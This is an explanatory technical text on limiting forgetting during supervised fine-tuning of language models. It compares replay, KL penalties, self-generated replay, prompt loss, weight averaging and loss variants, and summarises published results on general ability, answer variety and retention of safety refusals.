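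Sometimes the original data are available. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data are public. The recipe mixes the new demonstrations with instruction-following chats from the original data, long reasoning traces, and text generated by the unmodified model. Generated text is useful because developers can aim it at particular abilities, such as conversation or reasoning.

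### The KL penalty

A developer can also protect the model's outputs directly. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far these probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_0(v)}$$

It is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the starting model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.51 nats. The training loss becomes

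$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

with the divergence computed on the demonstrations. Unlike a distance penalty, this allows the weights to move freely as long as the outputs stay similar.

Computing the penalty requires the starting model's probabilities as well as the trained model's. According to Riemer and colleagues, this raises the computation in full fine-tuning by a factor of about 1.5 and requires a second copy of the weights. With a low-rank adapter, switching the adapter off gives the starting model, so no second copy is needed.

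### Replay and a KL penalty with 1,000 examples

Riemer and colleagues at IBM tested replay and the KL penalty on small datasets. They trained rank-32 adapters on four Qwen2.5 Instruct models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each run used 1,000 examples of one of five tasks: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. They ran every combination of task and settings with seven random seeds.

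They replayed one, three or seven extracts from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, for each training example. They measured general ability by the average score on their six benchmarks, and performance on the target task by BERTScore, which uses another model's internal vectors to compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference. The models scored about 81 on BERTScore before training.

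Each cell gives the change in general ability, followed by the change on the target task, averaged over the four models.

| Replay extracts per example | No KL penalty | $\lambda = 0.001$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15.4 / +2.5 | −8.4 / +2.7 | −1.2 / +1.8 | 0.0 / +0.7 |
| 1 | −5.4 / +2.4 | −2.8 / +2.6 | +0.1 / +1.5 | +0.2 / +0.4 |
| 3 | −4.6 / +2.5 | −2.0 / +2.7 | +0.1 / +1.7 | +0.1 / +0.4 |
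| 7 | −4.9 / +2.5 | −2.0 / +2.7 | −0.1 / +1.6 | −0.2 / +0.4 |

(The paper prints an average task gain of 2.7 for three extracts with no penalty, but its results for the four models average 2.5.)

Adding one extract of pretraining text per fine-tuning example prevented about two-thirds of the forgetting and left the task gain almost unchanged. Adding more extracts helped little, and seven take four times as much computation as one. A KL penalty of 0.01 prevented more forgetting than any number of extracts but reduced the task gain by over a quarter. Combining one extract with a penalty of 0.001 reduced the fall in general ability from 15.4 points to 2.8 and kept the full task gain.

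These results suggest that replay and a KL penalty complement each other. Replay limits changes in the model's behaviour on other text, where the developer has no reason to want them, while the penalty limits changes on the demonstrations, where she does want them. A strong penalty therefore slows learning.

#### The strength of the penalty

Surprisingly, the penalty removed most of the task gain in the experiment at $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppose the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.1, and every demonstration contains that token at that point. If the loss and the divergence were both averages per token, the optimal probability at this $\lambda$ would be 0.9996, so the penalty would hardly limit learning.

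One possible reason is that the software summed the divergence over all the tokens in a response but averaged the loss, which would make the penalty much stronger than it looks. Whatever the reason, a developer should check how her own software scales the two terms before copying these values. Trying several powers of ten is safer.

#### More forgetting in larger models

Without replay or a penalty, the larger models lost more general ability.

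| Model | General score before | After ordinary training | After one extract and $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 48.1 | 38.8 | 46.8 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 57.7 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 62.5 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 63.0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model scored lower than the smallest had before fine-tuning. It also lost a larger share of its score, 31% compared with 19% for the smallest, so its higher starting score does not by itself explain the result.

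This contradicts the formula of Bethune and colleagues, in which larger models forget less, but the two experiments measured different things. The formula predicts loss on pretraining text, while the IBM average includes programming and instruction-following tests, which require the model to write a full answer. A model of any size trained to write headlines may give very short answers to everything. Larger models start with higher scores on such tests, so they could lose a larger share of their average. This explanation is a guess, because Riemer and colleagues report only the average in their main results.

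The learning rate could also matter. The rate of 0.0001 came from preliminary runs on the model with 3 billion weights and was used for all four models, so it may have been too high for the larger ones. The comparison also lacks the simplest alternative, ordinary training at a lower rate. Joshi and colleagues found that a lower rate alone can prevent most forgetting, so part of the benefit of replay and the penalty here could come from repairing damage caused by a high rate.

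#### When a KL penalty does harm

Shi and colleagues report that a KL penalty did not effectively address overfitting in instruction tuning and made models worse at following instructions. Their main experiments started from base models, which hardly follow instructions, so a model kept close to its starting point would not learn the task. Riemer and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions well, so the same penalty protected an ability the developer would want to keep.

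### Replay text written by the model itself

A language model can generate its own replay text, because sampling from it produces text with roughly the same patterns as its training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, the researchers do this in three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, give the starting model only the marker that opens a new text, with no prompt.
2. Sample one token at a time at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.
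3. During fine-tuning, add a loss on these samples to the loss on the demonstrations.

The added loss can be the ordinary next-token loss or a KL penalty on the samples. In expectation the two are equivalent, because for text $x$ drawn from the starting model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + H(\pi_0)$$

The last term is the entropy of the starting model, which fine-tuning cannot change. The next-token loss estimates the divergence from one sampled token at each position. The KL penalty is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all tokens.

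Unlike the penalty that Riemer and colleagues used on demonstrations, this one applies to the replay text and puts the starting model first in the divergence. It is therefore largest when the fine-tuned model gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the starting model.

#### Experiments with self-generated text

The researchers pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty prevented the most forgetting and worked equally well on real pretraining text and on the model's own samples. The next-token loss did only slightly worse. An adapter without replay learned less and forgot more, but it was trained at the same learning rate of 0.00001, which is usually too low for adapters.

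They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Even after instruction tuning, the model produced varied text when given only the opening marker, including the start of a clinical trial report, a piece on the history of Cinderella and Python code. Llama's training data is private, so they used pretraining text from OLMo 3, an open model, as a substitute.

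A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text, but the ordinary next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. The researchers suggest that this loss forced the model to learn another new kind of text. The KL penalty only penalises changes in the model's outputs on the same text, so it has no effect until fine-tuning starts to change them.

This is a warning about ordinary replay with substitute text, although the method worked well for Riemer and colleagues, whose runs were much shorter. One pass over 1,000 extracts of up to 512 tokens each is at most about half a million tokens, probably too few for the model to learn much about a new collection of web pages. A developer with a few hundred demonstrations is closer to Riemer's case, but if general ability falls when she uses replay, a KL penalty on the same text is worth trying.

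#### The problem of variety

Riemer and colleagues also tried text generated by the model but had less success, finding it hard to get enough variety for the samples to make a meaningful difference. They do not give figures or explain how they generated the text, so it is unclear why the two teams disagree. If they used prompts, the samples may have covered only the subjects of those prompts. A temperature below 1 would also have reduced variety, and the equivalence with a KL penalty would no longer hold, because it requires samples that follow the model's own probabilities.

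Samples generated from the opening marker alone resemble web pages, books and code rather than conversations. The Verilog experiment does not show whether they preserve instruction-following or refusals, because it measured forgetting only with tests of science and general knowledge.

To keep desirable behaviour from the starting model, a developer could collect a few hundred varied prompts, including some harmful requests, and save that model's answers as replay data. Five hundred answers of 500 tokens each are only 250,000 tokens, which take little time to generate. She should read a sample of the answers before training on them, since replay will also preserve the starting model's mistakes.

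### Training on the prompts as well

The cheapest source of extra text is the demonstrations' own prompts. Shi and colleagues train the model on these too, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m+n}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the first $m$ tokens are the prompt and the other $n$ are the response. The sum leaves out the fixed markers that separate the two. The model already processes the prompt in ordinary training, so the method takes no extra steps and adds no setting to tune.

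The table compares ordinary SFT with this method on Llama-2-7B, using the same seven datasets as the noisy-embedding tests. The starting model averaged 49.3 on the 18 general tasks.

| Training set | Examples | Average on 18 tasks | Win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 → 49.6 | 33.1% → 32.9% |
| Dolly, filtered | 2,996 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 13.4% → 15.1% |
| Alpaca, filtered | 5,305 | 45.3 → 47.5 | 16.3% → 19.5% |
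| Dolly, filtered | 9,229 | 45.5 → 48.0 | 21.5% → 30.8% |
| Selected for TyDi QA | 13,533 | 48.2 → 48.7 | 5.1% → 10.1% |
| Selected for MMLU | 13,533 | 47.2 → 47.8 | 4.4% → 9.8% |
| Selected for BBH | 13,533 | 48.3 → 49.2 | 36.2% → 44.2% |

General ability improved on all seven datasets. The win rate improved on six and barely changed on LIMA, the smallest. In a separate test that held the ratio of prompt length to response length constant, the method helped more when there were fewer examples.

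Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. Models trained this way had a higher loss on their training data but a lower loss on new instruction data, and their answers overlapped less with the training responses.

The method works best when prompts are long and responses are short. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and its response has 50, about 95% of the scored tokens belong to the prompt, so the response is unlikely to dominate training. If the response is twice as long as the prompt, only a third of the scored tokens belong to the prompt. LIMA's long responses may therefore explain its small gain.

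Training on prompts is a limited substitute for replay. The prompts come from the target task, so they exercise few of the model's other abilities, and the same ones recur in every epoch. If all 500 prompts share one long instruction, the model will soon predict that instruction perfectly, and the instruction will then contribute almost nothing to the loss. The model may also memorise the prompts, which matters if they contain customers' messages or other private text.

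## How well the measures preserve out-of-domain behaviour when compared directly

Most experiments on forgetting compare one measure with ordinary fine-tuning, each with its own model, data and benchmarks. The few that compare several measures suggest that averaging the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights reduces forgetting with little extra computation. No measure has reliably preserved every kind of behaviour. A model can keep its general knowledge but follow unfamiliar instructions less well, give more uniform answers or refuse fewer harmful requests.

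### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, every method starts from the same model, trains on the same demonstrations and gets a similar amount of tuning. Forgetting should also be compared at equal gain on the target task, because a method can reduce forgetting just by making the model learn less.

Suppose a new penalty only halves the model's learning speed. The invented figures below give the change from the starting model, in points.

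| Steps | Ordinary run, target task | Ordinary run, general ability | With the penalty, target task | With the penalty, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +10 | −2 | +6 | −1 |
| 200 | +16 | −5 | +10 | −2 |
| 400 | +20 | −12 | +16 | −5 |

After 400 steps, the model trained with the penalty had gained 16 points on the target task and lost 5 points of general ability. The model trained without it had the same gain and loss after 200 steps, so stopping it there would have given the same result in half the time. By step 400 it had lost 12 points, which makes the penalty seem to prevent more than half of the forgetting when the models are compared at that step. If the penalty protected general ability, the model trained with it would have lost fewer than 5 points for the same 16-point gain.

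Two methods rarely produce checkpoints with exactly the same gain, so a developer can plot general ability against target score for all the checkpoints of each method and compare the curves, much as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* does for its penalties. If one method never reaches the other's best target score, that shortfall is also worth reporting.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, propose the simpler rule of choosing each method's settings by accuracy on the target task before comparing safety. They give the example of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited methods for keeping a model safe during adapter training. The original papers used different layers, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges, so comparing their results gives little evidence of which method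 is better. The rule prevents arbitrary choices of settings, but the chosen checkpoints may still differ in how much they have learned.

### Early stopping, penalties and averaging on the same data

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared several measures, including two penalties. The norm penalty grows with the size of the weights, and the other grows with their distance from the starting weights. They fine-tuned three base models on Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and scored them on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge.

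They also averaged each regularised model with its starting model:

$$\theta_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\theta_0 + \tau\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the starting weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned weights. A value of $\tau = 0$ gives the starting model, $\tau = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\tau = 0.8$ keeps 80% of every change. With a low-rank adapter, averaging means multiplying $BA$ by $\tau$.

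All the models in the table trained for one epoch, which serves as early stopping.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Norm penalty | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Distance penalty | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Norm penalty and averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Distance penalty and averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Both penalties improved the score on all three models, by a mean of 0.14 points, and averaging added another 0.19. Some of the individual gaps are too small to trust. Five runs of one method with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.085. The 0.07-point gain from adding averaging to the distance penalty on Llama could easily be due to chance, but the 0.29-point gain from adding it to the norm penalty on Qwen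 probably is not.

The search also favoured averaging. Hao and colleagues tried three learning rates for each method, four strengths for each penalty and nine values of $\tau$, so they compared three settings for ordinary fine-tuning and 108 for a penalty with averaging. They chose the settings by the loss on 600 separate validation examples, which limits the advantage from lucky test scores, but a finer search can still find a better model.

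On two of the three models, pulling the weights towards zero worked better than pulling them towards their starting values, and it is unclear why. Both penalties were added to the loss, so Adam rescaled their gradients, and their strengths cannot be compared with that of AdamW's usual weight decay.

In longer runs on Llama-3-8B, the MT-Bench score fell quickly with more epochs. This seems to contradict the experiments in which answers improved long after validation loss began to rise. The results may differ because Kaur and colleagues trained on answers from GPT-4-Turbo, which a GPT-4 judge is likely to favour, whereas people wrote the answers in Dolly. Imitating Dolly more closely may not raise the score from a GPT-4 judge.

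#### What the models retained

Hao and colleagues measured general ability on MMLU and on Commonsense-QA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. With Llama-3-8B, the fine-tuned models that scored highest on MT-Bench had forgotten more. Averaged models gave a better trade-off between MT-Bench score and forgetting, especially when $\tau$ was above 0.5.

They also trained a rank-32 adapter on two of the attention matrices in each layer.

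| Method, on Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | Commonsense-QA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty and averaging | 5.85 | 74.49% | 63.97% |
| Adapter | 5.83 | 73.71% | 65.29% |
| Adapter and averaging | 5.99 | 73.87% | 65.31% |

The first two models have almost the same MT-Bench score, so this compares the methods at roughly equal gain. The adapter retained less common sense but more general knowledge. Averaging the two benchmarks would hide this difference, because the methods' averages are within 0.3 points of each other.

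#### Why averaging might help

Hao and colleagues explain the gain with a linear regression model in which fine-tuning fits noise as well as the real pattern. Without averaging, the best distance penalty for the target task, $\lambda'$, follows the same formula as in the early-stopping example, so it is stronger when the data are noisier or scarcer. They prove that a suitable $\tau$ lowers the error on the target task, but only if the penalty is weaker than $\lambda'$, because at $\lambda'$ the weights already move the right distance.

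Averaging is a cruder correction than a well-chosen penalty. If $\lambda' = 1$, the weights should move 50% of the way to the training minimum in a direction with curvature 1, and 91% in a direction with curvature 10. With a penalty of only 0.1, they move 91% and 99% of the way. Averaging with $\tau = 0.55$ corrects the first figure to 50% but reduces the second to 54%, when it should be 91%. The best $\tau$ is therefore a compromise between directions.

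In practice, $\tau$ is easier to tune than the penalty strength. A developer can train once, test several values of $\tau$ on her validation prompts and on general tasks, and keep the one with the best trade-off, whereas each new penalty strength requires another training run. The proof also covers the combined error on the old and new tasks, which averaging reduces at penalties up to $2\lambda'$, because preserving old abilities calls for smaller changes.

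#### Other direct comparisons

Riemer and colleagues tested replay and a KL penalty separately and together, Kotha and Liang compared replay with weight decay, and Jain and colleagues compared noisy embeddings with dropout and weight decay. The results of these studies can't be combined into a ranking, because each used a different target task and a different test of what the model retained. No study seems to have tested all the measures on one model and dataset.

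The rule for choosing runs can also change the result. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, LoRA forgot the least in nine of 12 settings under one selection rule and in eight under another. LoRA still led, but a smaller lead might disappear under a different rule.

### Instruction-following and other tasks

In the broadest test on other tasks, by O'Neill and colleagues, models got worse on every customer task they had not been trained on, with scores falling by 0.05 to 0.44. The leasing score fell most, as the starting models already did well on it and so had the most room to fall.

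These figures are averages over adapters and full fine-tuning, so they do not show whether either method better preserved performance on the other tasks. They also cover only the longest runs, so they do not show how much of that performance stopping earlier would have preserved. O'Neill and colleagues repeated the test with larger datasets but left out the results because timeouts had spoiled many of the answers.

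One study attributes most of the drop in IFEval scores to fine-tuning at all, with further epochs making the drop worse. If so, stopping at the lowest validation loss prevents only part of the drop. But this varies between tasks. In the study's full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on support data, nearly nine-tenths of the drop came after the second epoch.

The sharpness of the final model may predict out-of-domain behaviour better than its validation loss does. O'Neill and colleagues estimated sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss curves around the final weights, in eight models, four trained with Muon and four with AdamW. Sharper models tended to score lower on IFEval. The rank correlation with IFEval score was −0.71 for sharpness and −0.36 for validation loss. In the runs of one to eight epochs, sharper models tended to do better on the trained task and slightly worse on IFEval. Eight models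 are too few to establish a rule, and nobody has shown that making a model flatter would preserve instruction-following.

Researchers have directly tested how instruction-following responds to the number of epochs, the learning rate, the optimiser and adapters. Riemer and colleagues included IFEval in the average score they used to evaluate replay and KL penalties. There seem to be no comparable tests of noisy embeddings, dropout or distance penalties. Averaging improved MT-Bench scores, but that training was meant to improve instruction-following, so the result does not show that averaging would preserve it while a model learns something else.

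### Variety of answers

A fine-tuned model may give good answers that are very similar to each other. This is a problem for creative writing and for any product that generates several answers and keeps the best.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models with 8 to 14 billion weights on Alpaca. They had each model answer the same prompt several times and used Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, to measure how many words and phrases the answers shared. A lower score means more variety. A judge model also rated the quality of the answers out of five.

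They compared the ordinary loss with four alternatives:

- **Focal loss** multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. With $\gamma = 2$, a token at $p = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its loss and one at $p = 0.5$ keeps 25%, so training concentrates on patterns the model has not yet learned.
- **GEM** computes the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and one alternative has 0.2, a sharpening temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.94 and 0.06. The remaining error looks smaller, so training pushes less hard towards certainty.
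- **TOFU**, their own method, combines the two.
- **λ-PR** gives tokens different weights to trade quality for variety.

The table gives averages over the six models. Each cell shows Self-BLEU, then quality.

| Training | Short stories | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.9 / 3.4 | 16.1 / 3.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4 / 4.6 | 43.6 / 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 / 4.5 | 27.8 / 4.0 |
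| GEM | 13.2 / 4.4 | 25.9 / 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 / 4.4 | 20.9 / 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 2.2 |

Ordinary SFT made answers more alike in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories, where the starting model kept reasoning about the task instead of writing.

Part of this loss of variety may be harmless, because the starting models often gave poor answers and incoherent texts share few words. Similarly, λ-PR produced by far the most variety but also the worst writing. Variety, like forgetting, is therefore best compared between models that do the task about equally well. By that standard, GEM and TOFU look promising. On short instructions, TOFU roughly halved the overlap between answers, while quality fell by less than 0.2 points.

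The variety was also useful in mathematics. In a separate experiment with three maths models, Klypa and Cherednichenko measured the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of several attempts. On the MinervaMath benchmark, TOFU raised this share by 5 to 8 points over ordinary SFT, although the average attempt was slightly less likely to succeed. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge, TOFU and ordinary SFT scored about the same.

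All the models were trained with low-rank adapters and still lost variety, so an adapter alone does not prevent the loss. It may still reduce the loss, since Biderman and colleagues found that adapters preserved more variety in programming solutions than full fine-tuning did. Klypa and Cherednichenko mention weight decay, noisy embeddings and averaging as other ways to preserve variety, but compare only loss functions. There also seems to be no direct test of replay or KL penalties. A KL penalty ought to help, because it discourages the model from becoming more certain than it was before fine-tuning, but it would also hold back learning.

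### Refusals of harmful requests

In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets can make a model less safe, though harmful data has a larger effect. In later experiments, the effect on safety has ranged from substantial damage to improvement, depending on the model, the training settings and the test.

#### Learning rate and number of epochs

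Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that damage to safety often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Better learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. The team identified unsafe responses by keyword search, which can miscount answers that avoid the expected phrases.

Some of the benefit of a low learning rate may come from the model learning less of the task. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made three models substantially less safe on most tasks, but it also generally made them more accurate on those tasks, so the two rates were not compared at equal gains in accuracy. The lower rate also did not always preserve safety. Mistral, initially the least safe of the three, still became much less safe.

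The evidence on early stopping is inconsistent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained adapters for five epochs and found that safety generally fell in the first two and then recovered. A developer who stopped after the second epoch could have kept one of the least safe checkpoints. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead reports that safety deteriorated during long fine-tuning. It attributes this to a partial conflict between the updates that improve task performance and those that keep the model safe.

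#### Adapters

Adapters do not reliably preserve refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training ordinary adapters on GSM8K made two models substantially less safe. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also reports damage from adapters, but suggests fine-tuning shifts safe behaviour within the model rather than erasing it. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after training on harmless data with an ordinary adapter, and to 99% with SaLoRA.

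Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether a more restricted adapter helps. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, judge the responses. The table shows accuracy on the trained task, then the share of responses judged harmful. SafeLoRA adjusts a trained adapter to keep its changes closer to those that made the original model safe. Science10k is a set of about 10,000 science questions with worked answers.

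| Model and task | Starting model | Ordinary adapter, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

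The first row shows why the rule for choosing a checkpoint matters. The safest SafeLoRA model had learned little, gaining less than 4 points on GSM8K. The most accurate one learned almost as much as the ordinary adapter but still gave fewer than half as many harmful responses. This protection did not extend to the science questions, where the most accurate SafeLoRA models were both less accurate and less safe than the ordinary adapters.

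Many of these differences are small. At a harmful rate of 5%, the standard error with 1,840 questions is about half a percentage point, before counting variation between training runs. The results also depend on which questions are used. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B looked much safer than its starting model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

#### Nonsense mistaken for harm

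Sometimes a safety score falls because the model can no longer answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-4B on ARC, where every answer is a single letter. The model then answered many of the harmful questions with single letters, and Llama Guard judged many of these harmless fragments unsafe. The most accurate checkpoint had a harmful rate of 49%, compared with 27% for the starting model.

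SafeLoRA reduced the rate to 6% on this task, but it also made the answers more coherent, so the drop overstates how much it protected refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers under another language model alongside any safety score. Reading a few dozen answers would also reveal the problem.

Refusal rates and harm scores can diverge even when the answers are coherent. A model may answer a dangerous question safely by explaining the risks, which counts as compliance but not as harm. For the smallest Llama model trained on Alpaca, the harm score often improved while the refusal rate got worse. A developer should decide which metric matters for the product before comparing regularisation techniques.

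#### Penalties and mixed-in data

KL penalties and replay have the weakest evidence here, although they did well on general ability. None of Riemer and colleagues' six benchmarks tests refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) tested an adaptive form of regularisation that kept the success rate of harmful requests between 1% and 9%, with about the same task performance as ordinary SFT. A constrained form of SFT became much less safe at higher learning rates. But some or all of the training examples in these experiments were harmful, so the results do not show how either method behaves when the demonstrations are harmless.

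Adding safety examples is a more direct way to preserve safety than replaying web text, but the choice of examples matters. In DataRx, training on safety examples that were hard for the model left it less likely to comply with harmful requests than training on easy ones. Giving safety and the fine-tuning task constant weights may also fail, as *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found.

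Klypa and Cherednichenko found that TOFU, which changes the loss to preserve variety, did not increase harmful compliance in the two models that had safeguards to begin with. No one seems to have directly tested how noisy embeddings, dropout, plain distance penalties or averaging affect refusals after harmless fine-tuning. In reasoning experiments by Ren and colleagues, maths data alone weakened refusals, which is a reason to test for this effect even when nothing in the demonstrations concerns safety.
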